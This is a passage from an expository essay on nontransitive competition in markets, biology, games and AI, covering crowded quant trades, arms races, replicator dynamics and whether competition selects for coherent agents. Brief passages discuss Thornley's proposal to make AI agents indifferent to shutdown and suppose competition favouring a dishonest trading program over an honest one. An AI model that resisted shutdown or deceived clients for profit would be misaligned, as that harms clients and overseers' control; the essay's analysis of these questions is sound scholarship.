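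Khandani and Lo propose that the trouble began when a large fund or bank trading desk, probably short of cash after losses on mortgage-related investments, quickly closed out a market-neutral portfolio. This lowered the prices of stocks that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short. These funds lost money, and their lenders and risk limits forced many of them to reduce their positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. When the selling stopped, prices recovered.

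Several details support this account. The main American share index rose on 7 and 8 August, so a general fall in the market did not cause the losses. The losses were worst among some of the medium-sized companies, where such funds had the most to gain. The rebound suggests that the companies' value had not permanently changed. In August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered huge losses in the bond market, the same simulated strategy was barely affected, perhaps because fewer funds then used similar methods with borrowed money. Khandani and Lo still called their explanation tentative, because they had no direct evidence of who sold what.

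In a follow-up with the same title (2011), Khandani and Lo used transaction data and a broader set of simulated portfolios, and concluded that the disruption began in July and lasted until the end of the year. They identified two episodes of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August. From 8 August, traders who normally profit by buying from hurried sellers also withdrew, leaving fewer buyers to slow the fall.

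The funds suffered because they resembled one another, without anyone having to discover a counter to their strategies. Whoever sold first did not profit from the others' losses. Under the formula 12 − 2*K*, a strategy becomes more profitable when its other users leave, but in August 2007 their departure first caused heavy losses. Returns improved afterwards for those who still had money to invest.

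### Recent losses in crowded trades

Quantitative funds lost money again in the summer of 2025, but more slowly. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025), an analysis by a company that sells financial risk models, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that quantitative stock funds lost 4.2 percent between June and late July. American stocks rose about 8 percent in the same period, and funds that relied on human stock-pickers avoided similar losses. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reports that the quantitative funds recovered some of their losses in the last week of July and ended the month down roughly 2 percent.

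MSCI found that heavily shorted stocks did unusually well while profitable companies lagged, which is bad for funds that short the first group and buy the second. Stocks that were both heavily shorted and volatile rose by more than the two characteristics would separately predict. Stocks with similar characteristics also moved together less closely than before. Funds that trade the same group of stocks tend to push them in the same direction, so MSCI interprets this change as a sign that funds were reducing positions they had in common. That is plausible but can't be confirmed without data on the funds' holdings. Other investors' enthusiasm for risky shares could have caused many of the losses, and the funds could have reduced their positions in response.

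A year later, Mackenzie and Cooper (2026) reported for Reuters in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* that quantitative funds had lost a quarter of their gains for the year in just over two weeks, with their average return falling from 14.4 percent on 22 June to 10.8 percent in early July. Goldman Sachs linked the losses to bets against crowded parts of the market. Stock-pickers lost 2.2 percent in the same period after crowding into technology shares, so the losses were less confined to quantitative funds than in 2007.

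In a closer parallel, Hedgeweek describes heavy losses among Chinese funds that had bought smaller companies and stocks that had recently risen, two popular choices that many investors abandoned at once. The funds had taken in a lot of new money in 2025, which left many with larger and more concentrated positions to sell.

### AI and the life of a signal

If many funds train similar AI models on the same data, they may find the same opportunities and exhaust them sooner. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, express this as a half-life, the time it takes for a signal to lose half its value:

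*h* = ln 2/(*θ* + *δ*).

Here *θ* is the rate at which the signal would decay without AI, and *δ* is the extra decay caused by AI, which depends on how many institutions use it and how similar their predictions are. Meng and Chen set *θ* at 0.012 per month, which gives a half-life of 58 months. They estimate that the half-life falls to 18 months when 70 percent of institutions use AI, which implies a *δ* of about 0.027.

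They write that each new adopter shortens the half-life by more than the last, but their result that the half-life *h* is a convex, decreasing function of adoption implies that each shortens it by less. If the decay rate *δ* rises linearly with adoption, the first 35 percentage points of adoption cut the half-life by about 30 months and the next 35 cut it by 9.

Meng and Chen also predict what they call a Red Queen equilibrium, in which every institution pays for AI to keep up with the rest and none earns any net alpha from it. They estimated *θ* from the decay of published strategies, which may already include the effects of imitation, and tested the model on simulated portfolios and simulated hedge fund returns, so their estimates don't measure how AI has changed actual returns. The reported 42 percent increase in the similarity of institutions' portfolios between 2013 and 2024 also comes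 from a simulation, calibrated to the institutions' filings.

AI might also help traders avoid crowded signals. *AlphaAgent* (2025) uses language models to search for signals that fewer traders exploit. In a five-year test on 500 Chinese stocks, three standard methods began with correlations of between 0.022 and 0.036 between predicted and actual returns, but these fell to almost zero. The correlation for AlphaAgent's signals stayed at about 0.02. The paper attributes much of the standard methods' decline to crowding, but does not measure how many investors used those methods. The test also used historical prices, so it cannot show how long the new signals would last once funds began trading on them.

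### What markets reward

A simple betting market shows how wealth can flow to traders with accurate beliefs. A coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. Alice knows this, while Bob thinks the coin is fair. Before each toss, they buy tickets that pay a dollar if the coin lands heads or a dollar if it lands tails. Alice spends 60 percent of her wealth on heads tickets and the rest on tails tickets, while Bob splits his wealth evenly. If they start with equal wealth, a heads ticket costs 55 cents, the average of their estimates. Heads then makes Alice 9 percent richer and Bob 9 percent poorer, while tails makes Alice 11 percent poorer and Bob 11 percent richer. Heads is common enough that Alice will eventually own nearly everything.

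It can take a long time, however. After 100 tosses, Bob will still be richer than Alice about 18 percent of the time. Real investors face a similar problem. Scholl and colleagues consider a strategy whose Sharpe ratio, its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, is 0.6 a year, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary share index. The time needed to detect a difference of Δ*S* with a confidence of *s* standard deviations is about

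(*s*/Δ*S*)²,

so being sure of this improvement at two standard deviations would take (2/0.1)², or 400 years. Investors who move their money sooner will often be rewarding luck.

Traders who forecast accurately can still fail if they bet too much to survive a run of losses. A trader who knew the coin's true odds and put everything on heads at 55 cents would earn 9 percent per toss on average, more than Alice, but would be ruined by the first tails. August 2007 was a milder case, in which a fund could be right about which shares were too cheap and still lose money if it had borrowed so much that it had to sell before prices recovered.

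Markets do not necessarily eliminate traders who forecast badly. In the model of Scholl and colleagues, noise traders hold more wealth at the balance point than trend followers or value investors do. They also have the highest Sharpe ratio, 0.50, compared with 0.44 for trend followers and 0.31 for value investors. Selection by wealth can therefore preserve a strategy that makes little use of information. This is not evidence that random trading is profitable in real markets, because Scholl and colleagues deliberately chose settings that allowed each strategy to be profitable at some distribution of wealth.

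Even when selection works as expected, it removes the advantage that drove it. As Alice gets richer, her estimate has more influence on the price, and a heads ticket approaches 60 cents. At that price, she no longer profits from what she knows about the coin. To win more, she needs to know something else that the market does not. If the coin changes and she doesn't adjust her bets, a newcomer who notices the change can start taking her wealth.

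## What decides whether rivals circle, escalate or settle

Most of the cases so far involve nontransitive dominance, but their outcomes differ. In the table, "memory" means that old opponents, or records of them, still influence new strategies. "Mixing" means that one competitor can vary its strategy from contest to contest.

| Case | Nontransitive dominance | What adapts | Memory | Mixing | Outcome |
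|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock-paper-scissors in the laboratory** | Yes | Players' choices | Short | Yes | Cycle |
| **Penalty kicks** | Yes | Players' choices | Yes | Yes | Stable mixture |
| **Side-blotched lizards** | Yes | Shares of the morphs | No | Some males change once | Cycle |
| **Wall lizards** | Unknown | Shares of the colours | No | No | Takeover by a newcomer |
| ***E. coli* on static plates** | Yes | Shares of the strains | No | No | Mixture of moving patches |
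| ***E. coli* in flasks** | Yes | Shares of the strains | No | No | Takeover |
| **Yeast** | Yes | Yeast and their virus | No | No | Successive takeovers |
| **Water fleas and parasites** | Probably | Both sides | Perhaps, through dormant stages | No | Probable cycle |
| **Bacteria and phages in rich medium** | More so with time | Both sides | No | No | Arms race, then fluctuating selection |
| **Go attackers and defenders** | Yes | Both programs | Yes | Little | Arms race |
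| **Core War** | Sometimes | The newest program | Yes, in the full version | No | Broad improvement, few cycles |
| **StarCraft league** | Yes | Agents in training | Yes | Across the league | Mostly an arms race |
| **Chess** | Uncertain | Players and openings | Yes | Yes | Mostly a stable ranking |
| **Card games** | Yes | Decks and the publisher's rules | Yes | Between matches | Turnover, no documented return |
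| **Trading strategies** | Unknown | Capital and methods | Yes | Yes | Falling returns |

Nontransitive dominance appears alongside every kind of outcome, so it makes a cycle possible but does not guarantee one. Because the cases also differ in many ways, the best evidence about any one condition comes from experiments that changed little else.

### Memory of past opponents

In Core War, the same search produced far fewer cycles with a long list of old champions than with a short one. The Go defenders also learned from earlier attacks, but nobody ran the nine rounds without that memory for comparison.

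Memory produces an arms race only if some new strategy can beat all the remembered opponents. Rock-paper-scissors has no such strategy, so a learner that keeps every old move ends up with the equal mixture. Memory can also lengthen a cycle without ending it, as in fictitious play, where players repeat each move for longer and longer before switching.

Populations can also have a kind of memory if some individuals lie dormant and return generations later. Chacón, González-Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Dormancy stabilizes non-transitive competitive dynamics*, added dormancy to a model of three types that play rock-paper-scissors. Without dormancy, a large population cycled indefinitely, and in a small one a single type took over in fewer than 50 generations. With enough dormancy, the population settled near equal shares, and no type took over in the first 250 generations. Returning individuals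 reflect the average of past populations, so they pull the current population toward the middle of the cycle. Water fleas and their parasites also have dormant stages, but the model describes a single population, so its result may not carry over to them.

### The cost of keeping old defences

Competitors tend to lose a costly defence once the threat becomes rare, which lets old opponents succeed again.

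Lopez Pascua and colleagues let bacteria and phages coevolve in rich and poor medium, then tested 120 bacterial isolates from each community against 120 phages. Five of the six rich communities showed the steady trend of an arms race, compared with two of the six poor ones. In three of the poor communities, the range of bacteria that the phages could infect and the range of phages that the bacteria could resist went up and down without a trend.

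This fits the idea that fitness trade-offs matter, but scarce food has two effects. It increases the fitness that bacteria lose by resisting phages, and it keeps both populations small, so bacteria meet fewer phages and gain less from resistance. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, later added nutrients to soil containing the same two species, but fluctuating selection continued. The bacteria became more numerous and the phages scarcer, which may have cancelled any shift towards an arms race.

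The burden of keeping a trait is not the only reason for such losses, since the yeast lost a toxin that carried no measurable burden. A burdensome defence can also last, as it did in the Go defenders, which faced an attacker in every round. The burden therefore has to be weighed against how often the old threat returns.

### Randomizing and responding to the opponent

A penalty taker can switch sides at the next kick, but a phage cannot change which bacteria it infects. A phage population adapts only as some phages leave more offspring than others, and the hosts may have changed by the time it does. This delay helps explain why parasites trail their hosts in a cycle while kickers and goalkeepers stay close to equilibrium.

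But students in the laboratory could also switch strategies freely, and they still cycled. The outcome seems to depend on how strongly competitors respond. Large adjustments may have kept the students cycling even in the stable game, much as investors who overreact to last year's returns can keep moving in and out of a crowded strategy.

Flexible males made the simulated lizard population much less likely to lose an allele, but they don't guarantee that a population will keep its variation. Corl and colleagues mention that side-blotched lizards have lost their colour variation eight times, although it has persisted for millions of years overall.

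### Local and global interaction

The most direct test of this condition is Kerr's experiment with *E. coli*, in which all three strains survived only where neighbours stayed together. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, explains part of the difference. On a surface, toxin producers can occupy the space their toxin clears, but in a well-mixed liquid they share the benefit with every other survivor.

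That experiment lasted only a week, and local interaction does not always preserve a cycle for longer. In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) engineered three *E. coli* strains, each with a toxin that killed one of the others, and grew them together on agar for up to 30 days at five starting densities. The strain with the weakest toxin took over at four of the densities. It killed its target so slowly that the target had time to eliminate the third strain, and then the weakest strain beat the target. The same strain won again when the researchers reversed the cycle. All three strains survived at the fifth density, but the researchers ran each density only once, so this could have been luck.

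The growth medium also affects whether rivals coexist. In *Nutrient-responsive regulation determines biodiversity in a colicin-mediated bacterial community*, a colicin-producing strain, a sensitive strain and a resistant strain coexisted in small structured habitats with one medium, but the sensitive strain nearly died out with two other media.

Mixing affects hosts and parasites differently from Kerr's three strains. Gómez and colleagues found fluctuating selection in undisturbed soil and in soil they stirred daily, but an arms race in soil they shook continuously in water. More frequent encounters probably made resistance to many phages more valuable. In Kerr's flasks, mixing let one strain take over. One likely reason for the difference is that the three strains had to compete as they were, while the bacteria and phages in soil kept evolving new defences and attacks.

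Online card players can face almost any deck, so interaction is global, but a beaten deck does not go extinct. Its list survives, and anyone who has the cards can play it again if the rules still allow it.

### New strategies from outside

A new type can complete a cycle or destroy one. In *Why is cyclic dominance so rare?*, Park, Pichugin and Traulsen (2020) simulated a population in which new types kept arising by mutation. Among trios in which every pair had a clear winner, only 3.3 percent were cycles, compared with the quarter expected if each winner were random. Cyclic trios lasted about as long as ranked ones, so cycles were rare because they seldom formed.

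One reason is that a mutant usually beats whatever its parent beats and loses to whatever its parent loses to, which makes it hard for parent, mutant and rival to form a circle. Relatedness explains only part of the shortfall, though. Even among unrelated types with random payoffs, only 7.7 percent of trios formed cycles, because how well a type does against its own kind affects its relations with both of the others.

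The Go adversary fits this account because it started from random play instead of descending from KataGo. The yeast do not fit, since all three strains belonged to a single lineage. The model also leaves out trade-offs and local interaction, either of which could make cycles more common.

Evidence on how common cycles are among real microbes is mixed. Park and colleagues cite a study of 20 bacterial strains from a single grain of soil, in which only 3 of almost 1,000 trios formed a cycle. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* describes cyclic dominance as widespread among microbes, because many make toxins that kill some competitors and spare others. How often researchers find cycles may depend on whether the bacteria they study make such toxins.

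### Why similar competitors form hierarchies

*The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect rankings. Suppose three rock-paper-scissors players all choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, except that each plays a favourite move in a random 1 percent of games. Against opponents who play rock most often, paper is a good favourite and scissors a bad one. The player who favours paper therefore beats the one who favours rock by about 0.0026 points per game, and the one who favours rock beats the one who favours scissors by the same amount. The player who favours paper also beats the one who favours scissors, by just under 0.005 points, because they both play their favourites, and scissors wins, in only one game in 10,000.

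The players thus form a ranking in a game famous for having none. In general, for competitors *x* and *y* whose traits are close to some common point, the advantage of *x* over *y* is

*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*) + *h*(*x*, *y*),

where *r* is a rating that changes linearly with the traits and *h* is everything else. If performance varies smoothly, shrinking the differences between competitors tenfold shrinks the rating differences tenfold but *h* a hundredfold. Any cycle has to come from *h*, so as competitors become more alike, the probability that they form a perfect hierarchy approaches 1.

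Selection often makes competitors more alike by favouring the same traits in all of them. Cebra and Strang simulated this in randomly generated games with four traits. Even populations that started out perfectly cyclic ended with a cyclic component of about 6 percent. Only larger mutations, which kept the population diverse, prevented convergence to a hierarchy.

The argument fails if the rating is flat where competitors gather. Suppose the three players start from the equal mixture instead. No favourite has an advantage against that mixture, so only the rare meetings between favourites affect the result, and each player beats the next by 0.0001 in a circle. Making the players more alike shrinks the margins but never breaks the cycle. The equal mixture is also the equilibrium, so adaptation may well lead competitors to the point where this exception applies. The exception requires at least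 two traits, because with a single trait the part of *h* that could sustain the cycle cancels out.

Small changes to a competitor may also change its performance abruptly. A yeast strain that loses its immunity differs little from its parent but can die from an old toxin. Kumar and colleagues report that a small change to a Core War program can completely alter the result of a battle. Bacteria that differ by only one or two mutations can also depart from additivity. Ascensao and colleagues found deviations of typically around 20 percent in several combinations of strains, though these need not change which strain wins.

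The theory does not cover diverse competitors, such as KataGo, its adversary and a human amateur. Cebra and Strang cite Go as a game that looks highly transitive until someone searches for unusual opponents. They also assume that competitors' traits do not affect who meets whom, but traits do affect this in many animal groups and on chess websites that pair players with similar ratings.

### Cases that fit badly

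The payoffs in the stable laboratory game and the students' freedom to mix strategies should have led play to settle, but the groups kept circling. None of the five conditions predicts this unless we also assume that people adjust too much or react mainly to their last result.

On the horse chestnut leaves, the phages showed fluctuating selection while the bacteria showed an arms-race pattern. Both lived on the same trees and met at the same rate, so neither mixing nor arrivals from outside easily explains the difference. It might arise because attack and defence reduce fitness by different amounts, but the time-shift tests did not measure this. The engineered *E. coli* strains interacted locally and formed a complete cycle of dominance, yet one strain usually took over, and the outcome depended on the relative strength of the toxins.

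The conditions fit trading strategies least well, because crowding can lower returns without any strategy beating another. They were easier to apply to contests with a winner and a loser.

### Cycles seen and cycles inferred

Researchers have observed strategies taking turns in the laboratory games and among side-blotched lizards. For the water fleas, they inferred fluctuating selection from three time points per comparison. They identified the cycles among yeast strains, Pokémon decks, and KataGo and its opponents from tables of pairwise results, which show which competitor beats which but not whether the strategies ever take turns.

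The table itself may be wrong if missing results were filled in. Strang, Abbott and Thomas warn in *The Network HHD* (2020) that filling them in by random sampling exaggerates nontransitivity. The chess tables filled them in with the Elo formula, which understates nontransitivity because its predictions always follow a ranking.

The number of pairings also affects whether a cycle appears. If A has played B and B has played C, no cycle can appear until A plays C, so a results table with few pairings can miss a real cycle. Strang and colleagues prove that, on average, the cyclic component grows with the number of pairs who could meet.

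## Whether adaptive adversaries select for coherent agents

Gustafsson's academic, who paid 60 dollars to get back the contract they started with, faced a single dean. The case for expecting competition to produce coherent agents imagines many such deans, and agents that cannot afford to keep paying them. It runs as follows:

1. An adversary can offer an incoherent agent a series of choices that leaves it with a sure loss.
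2. Where agents compete, some adversary will find such a series and offer it.
3. Agents that keep losing in this way disappear, or they or their designers correct the fault.
4. The agents that remain are therefore coherent.

Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that an AI has reason to maximize expected utility because agents that choose otherwise do worse by their own standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, expects strong optimization to remove any inconsistency that humans could predict and that could be fixed with few resources, though subtler ones could remain.

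Incoherent choices can waste resources even without an adversary. If a hospital spends $1 million to save one life but refuses to spend $100,000 to save another, it could save more lives on the same budget. A better-run hospital might replace it without trying to exploit it.

### Is there always a sure loss?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputes the first step. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems said to show that any agent that does not maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, derives a utility function from axioms about preferences and does not involve losses. Money-pump arguments do involve losses, but they need further assumptions about how agents choose.

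Thornley's main example is an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that the agent cannot rank some pairs of options. Suppose a violinist prefers an orchestra job at $41,000 to the same job at $40,000, but has no preference between either one and a teaching job. If the violinist were indifferent between teaching and the lower-paid orchestra job, they would prefer the higher-paid one to teaching, so their lack of preference is not indifference. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give teaching the same utility as both orchestra jobs, even though the violinist prefers one of them to the other.

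An adversary could offer to swap the better orchestra job for the teaching job, and then the teaching job for the worse orchestra job. The violinist has no preference against either swap and might accept both, losing 1,000 dollars. The violinist can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. A violinist who follows this rule keeps the teaching job and still has incomplete preferences.

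A common reply is that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the term could cover any result linking a particular kind of self-defeating choice to a kind of inconsistency. Such theorems exist, but each supports only some of the requirements of expected utility theory. Competition might therefore eliminate cyclic preferences but not incomplete ones. In 2025 Thornley proposed training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they would have no preference about when they are shut down. Competition could undermine this proposal if it forced agents to complete their preferences.

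In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximized expected utility. Bales concludes that the argument fails, but that understanding why helps us work out how to model advanced systems.

### How much coherence would tell us

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection, about what follows from step 4. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes it, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. An agent that twitches at random maximizes a function that gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. The academic's trades also maximize some utility function, for example one that values the act of trading.

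The objection is correct if utility may depend on anything, but it is weaker once we know something about what an agent wants. If the academic wants money and good contracts and has no taste for trading, the 60 dollars are a loss. Grace argues against Shah that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts adds that this pressure may require an agent to have some minimal goal-directedness already, and that it does not mean advanced AI must be coherent.

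A trading program that pursues profit but never lies to clients can be just as coherent as one that pursues only profit, because its utility function can rank whole histories, including its own actions, instead of only final bank balances. Competition may still favor the program that pursues only profit if honesty costs money.

### Adversaries need victims

Finding an incoherent agent takes effort. To profit, an adversary has to learn which of the agent's preferences form a cycle, get the agent to trade, and gain enough from the trades to justify the search. As incoherent agents become rarer, the expected gain from searching for them falls.

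Consider a simple model in which agents multiply in proportion to their success. Incoherent agents start out a tenth as common as otherwise identical coherent ones and lose 0.01 per unit of time to adversaries. If that loss stayed constant, the ratio of incoherent to coherent agents would halve about every 69 units. If adversaries instead attacked less as victims became rarer, so that the loss fell in proportion to the ratio, the first halving would take 100 units, the next 200 and the one after that 400. As the decline slowed, a small inflow of new incoherent agents could replace those that disappeared.

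Correcting an exploited agent may also leave it incoherent. The academic could keep the cyclic preferences but refuse to deal with that dean, or resolve never to buy back a contract once given up. Designers who fix only the trades that have already cost them money could end up like the developers of the defended Go programs, which kept losing to new attacks. Those programs misjudged positions, though, and need not have had inconsistent preferences.

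### The objection from nontransitivity

The third step treats repeated losses as a sign that an agent is faulty, but in a nontransitive game an agent can also lose repeatedly because its opponents play the counter to its strategy. If most of a population plays rock, a coherent agent that plays scissors does badly, while an agent with cyclic preferences does well if it plays paper and loses only a little to money pumps. When scissors becomes common, the first agent does better and the second does badly, again for reasons unrelated to coherence. If there is no best strategy, one might doubt that selection would settle on any particular kind of agent.

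A cycle of strategies does not imply a cycle of preferences, as the example of the dice player showed. A coherent agent can keep changing its move to beat its opponents, or play the equilibrium mixture, while its preferences stay the same.

In large games, nobody can compute the equilibrium. A coherent agent has to rely on an imperfect strategy, which a rival can exploit, and repairing one weakness may create or leave others. We should therefore expect coherent agents to go on losing games. These losses don't make them incoherent, since they may be doing the best they can with what they know. But the losses do weaken the claim that selection acts on coherence at all, because an occasional bad trade hardly affects an agent's results compared with a weakness as large as KataGo's vulnerability to ring attacks.

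Selection can favour coherence without favouring any one strategy. Gains and losses from a nontransitive cycle reverse as the population changes, whereas a money pump always leaves its victim worse off. In the long run, a small loss that never reverses can matter more than large losses that do, depending on how strategies spread.

### A twin that pays a fee

A population that plays rock-paper-scissors could include a fourth strategy, the twin, which plays rock but loses an extra amount *e* each round. This amount could represent what an incoherent agent loses to money pumps. Rock strictly dominates the twin because it earns *e* more whatever the rest of the population does.

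Let *x* be rock's share, *y* the twin's share, *f* rock's payoff and *F* the average payoff. Under the replicator equation, rock's proportional growth rate is *f* − *F* and the twin's is *f* − *e* − *F*. The ratio *y*/*x* therefore grows at the difference between these rates, which is −*e*. After time *t*, it is

*y*(*t*)/*x*(*t*) = (*y*(0)/*x*(0)) exp(−*et*).

Both *f* and *F* cancel. They may keep changing as the population cycles, but the changes affect rock and its twin equally. With a fee of 0.01, the ratio halves about every 69 time units (ln 2/0.01 ≈ 69.3) and falls to about a thousandth of its starting value after 690. The twin's share can still rise for a while when paper is scarce and scissors are common, because every strategy that plays rock is then gaining, but the twin gains less than rock does.

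The nontransitivity objection fails in this case because the version of rock that pays the fee steadily declines, even though the population never settles on a strategy. If paper and scissors also have versions with and without the fee, the same calculation applies to them.

Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that the replicator equation eliminates any strategy that is strictly dominated by another single strategy, if all strategies are present at the start. Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang extended this in 1992 to every rule under which strategies with higher payoffs have higher proportional growth rates. Viossat (2011), who surveys such results, calls avoiding strictly dominated strategies the most basic rationality concept that evolution might support.

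Sometimes only a mixture dominates a strategy. Suppose the fourth move loses 0.1 points to each of rock, paper and scissors and ties with itself. None of the three always earns more than the fourth move, since each loses a full point to one of the others. But the equal mixture always earns 0.1 more. The replicator equation eliminates the fourth move as well, because its share divided by the geometric mean of the other three shares shrinks as exp(−0.1*t*). Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, call the property responsible convex monotonicity. If a mixture earns more than some strategy, the average growth rate of the mixture's ingredients, weighted as in the mixture, must exceed that strategy's growth rate. They prove that this property is sufficient, and "essentially necessary", for eliminating strictly dominated strategies.

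### What the twin argument needs

The incoherent agent that plays rock disappears because the population also contains a coherent agent that plays rock. An incoherent agent can last indefinitely if no coherent agent plays the same strategy.

Suppose that rock and scissors players are coherent, while every paper player is incoherent and loses 0.3 from its payoff as a result. The population balances at 43.3 percent rock, 33.3 percent paper and 23.3 percent scissors, where all three have a payoff of −0.1. Paper's share is the same as in the game without the penalty. Scissors players are rarer and rock players more common, so paper meets more opponents it beats and fewer that beat it, which makes up for the penalty. If the population starts elsewhere, it circles this point, and under the replicator equation paper's average share over time is still a third. The nontransitivity objection succeeds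 here because the cycle protects the incoherent agents. Once some coherent paper players arrive, however, the ratio of incoherent to coherent paper players halves every 2.3 time units.

A coherent twin is easy to imagine for a one-word strategy but may be hard to produce for a complicated agent, because removing an inconsistency can also change how the agent plays. The final Go defender, for example, resisted old attacks but usually lost to the undefended network. If every available repair has such side effects, selection is between two different strategies rather than a strategy and its twin, and the nontransitive cycle can determine the result.

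Coherence may also be a disadvantage, because checking every choice for consistency takes time and energy. If checking lowers an agent's growth rate by *c* per round but prevents a loss of *e*, the ratio of incoherent to coherent agents changes as exp(−(*e* − *c*)*t*). When *e* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.02, this ratio doubles every 69 rounds. Biologists similarly argue that animals can benefit from rules of thumb that are quick and usually right, even if they sometimes lead to inconsistent choices.

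The formula also applies to coherent agents that forgo some income. If honesty costs a trading program 0.01 per round, the program declines relative to an otherwise identical dishonest one exactly as fast as a program that loses 0.01 per round to money pumps. Under the replicator equation, selection acts against avoidable losses in general, including those caused by incoherence.

### When dominated strategies survive

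Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, show that whether dominated strategies are eliminated also depends on how agents switch strategies. The replicator equation fits players who copy one another, but Hofbauer and Sandholm studied rules under which players can also adopt a strategy that hardly anyone uses.

One is the Smith dynamic, named after Michael Smith. From time to time, each player compares their current payoff with those of the other strategies and may switch to any that does better, even if it isn't the best. The chance of switching to a given strategy is proportional to the gain.

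An unstable version of rock-paper-scissors shows how this helps a dominated strategy. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −2. Scissors has a twin that always scores 0.3 less. The population is currently 20 percent rock, 60 percent paper, 19 percent scissors and 1 percent twin.

| Strategy | Share | Current payoff | Gain from switching to scissors | Gain from switching to the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
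| **Rock** | 20% | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| **Paper** | 60% | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Scissors** | 19% | 0.2 | – | None |
| **Twin** | 1% | −0.1 | 0.3 | – |

Some rock and paper players switch to the twin because doing so improves their payoffs. About twice as many players switch to scissors, but the twin has far fewer players to begin with, so its proportional growth is about nine times as fast. Under the replicator equation, the twin would shrink relative to scissors even at this moment.

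The twin survives because play in the unstable game does not settle at an equilibrium. Each time the cycle returns to a phase in which scissors does well, more players switch to the twin from strategies that are doing worse. At an equilibrium, every strategy in use would earn the same and the twin would earn less, so players would leave it, none would join, and it would die out. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore call the survival of dominated strategies a disequilibrium phenomenon.

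The proof starts with a twin that earns exactly the same payoffs as Scissors. As the population cycles, Scissors and the twin become equally common, and each repeatedly exceeds a sixth of the population. Lowering the twin's payoffs by a sufficiently small amount changes the motion only slightly, so the population still cycles and the twin, now strictly dominated, still repeatedly exceeds a sixth. This holds from all starting points except a small set around the equilibria.

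Hofbauer and Sandholm computed numerically how large the fee could be. Besides the Smith dynamic, they tested the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, in which players move to strategies that earn more than the population's average, whatever they themselves earn. The table shows the largest fee at which the twin keeps returning to a given share of the population.

| Share to which the twin keeps returning | Largest fee, Brown–von Neumann–Nash | Largest fee, Smith |
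|---|---|---|
| **At least 10%** | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| **At least 5%** | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| **At least 1%** | 0.22 | 0.66 |

These are large penalties in a game where a win earns 1. The twin does better under the Smith dynamic because players with very low payoffs will switch to a strategy even if its payoff is still below average.

The main theorem covers any rule with four properties. Small changes in payoffs or shares must cause only small changes in players' behaviour. Strategies with higher payoffs must tend to grow faster. The population must not settle where somebody could still gain by switching. If the best reply is a strategy nobody uses, some players must start using it. For every such rule, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove this by constructing a game whose payoffs push the population away from the equilibrium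 when it is close and back towards it when it is far away, so play keeps moving. The theorem does not imply that dominated strategies survive in every game, but Hofbauer and Sandholm expect similar results wherever play fails to converge.

The twin can survive even when players depart only slightly from pure imitation. It does so in one example where a loss has a payoff of −1.1 and players' behaviour is nine tenths replicator equation and one tenth Smith dynamic. If players always switch to the best strategy, the twin gets no newcomers and disappears, but it can survive if they sometimes make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare and the twin's payoff penalty is tiny, its share repeatedly approaches two sevenths. Errors alone would keep every strategy in use, but when they are this rare, that effect is far too small to explain the twin's share.

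Imitation does not guarantee that dominated strategies disappear either. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) link their survival to whether the imitation rule favours rare strategies. The standard rules do not, but some reasonable ones do. For example, a player might ask several others what they use, list the different answers and pick one at random. A strategy that one person mentioned is then as likely to be picked as one that five people mentioned. Dominated strategies can survive under large classes of rules that favour rare strategies, and the paper shows that they can also survive under some that favour common ones.

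These results weaken the third step of the selection argument, but they concern strategies more directly than agents. A player who switches from rock to the twin of scissors may have coherent preferences but not have noticed that ordinary scissors is better. Hofbauer and Sandholm argue that people may be unable to make this comparison in a large, complicated game. They do not expect people to use strategies they know to be dominated.

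The way agents spread therefore matters. When traders reinvest their profits, selection works much as in the replicator equation, and steady losses to money pumps eventually put a trader at a disadvantage. A company that replaces a poor AI agent with any better one it finds behaves more like a player in the Smith dynamic. An agent with a small, permanent flaw could then keep gaining users from worse agents, particularly if the best choice of agent keeps changing.

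### When evolution seems to favour cyclic choice

Some biological models suggest that selection can favour intransitive choice itself. In a 2007 model by Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer, animals that maximize their fitness violate transitivity. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) reports the same result in a model of an animal that maximizes its rate of food gain. This happens because some foods may soon vanish or reappear, and the foods available now help predict what will be available next.

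A simplified version of the 2014 model has three foods. The animal has 20 minutes.

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Energy per minute | Later availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 20 | 20 minutes | 1.0 | Disappears unless taken at once |
| **B** | 8 | 5 minutes | 1.6 | Remains if present at the start |
| **C** | 18 | 10 minutes | 1.8 | Disappears unless taken at once |

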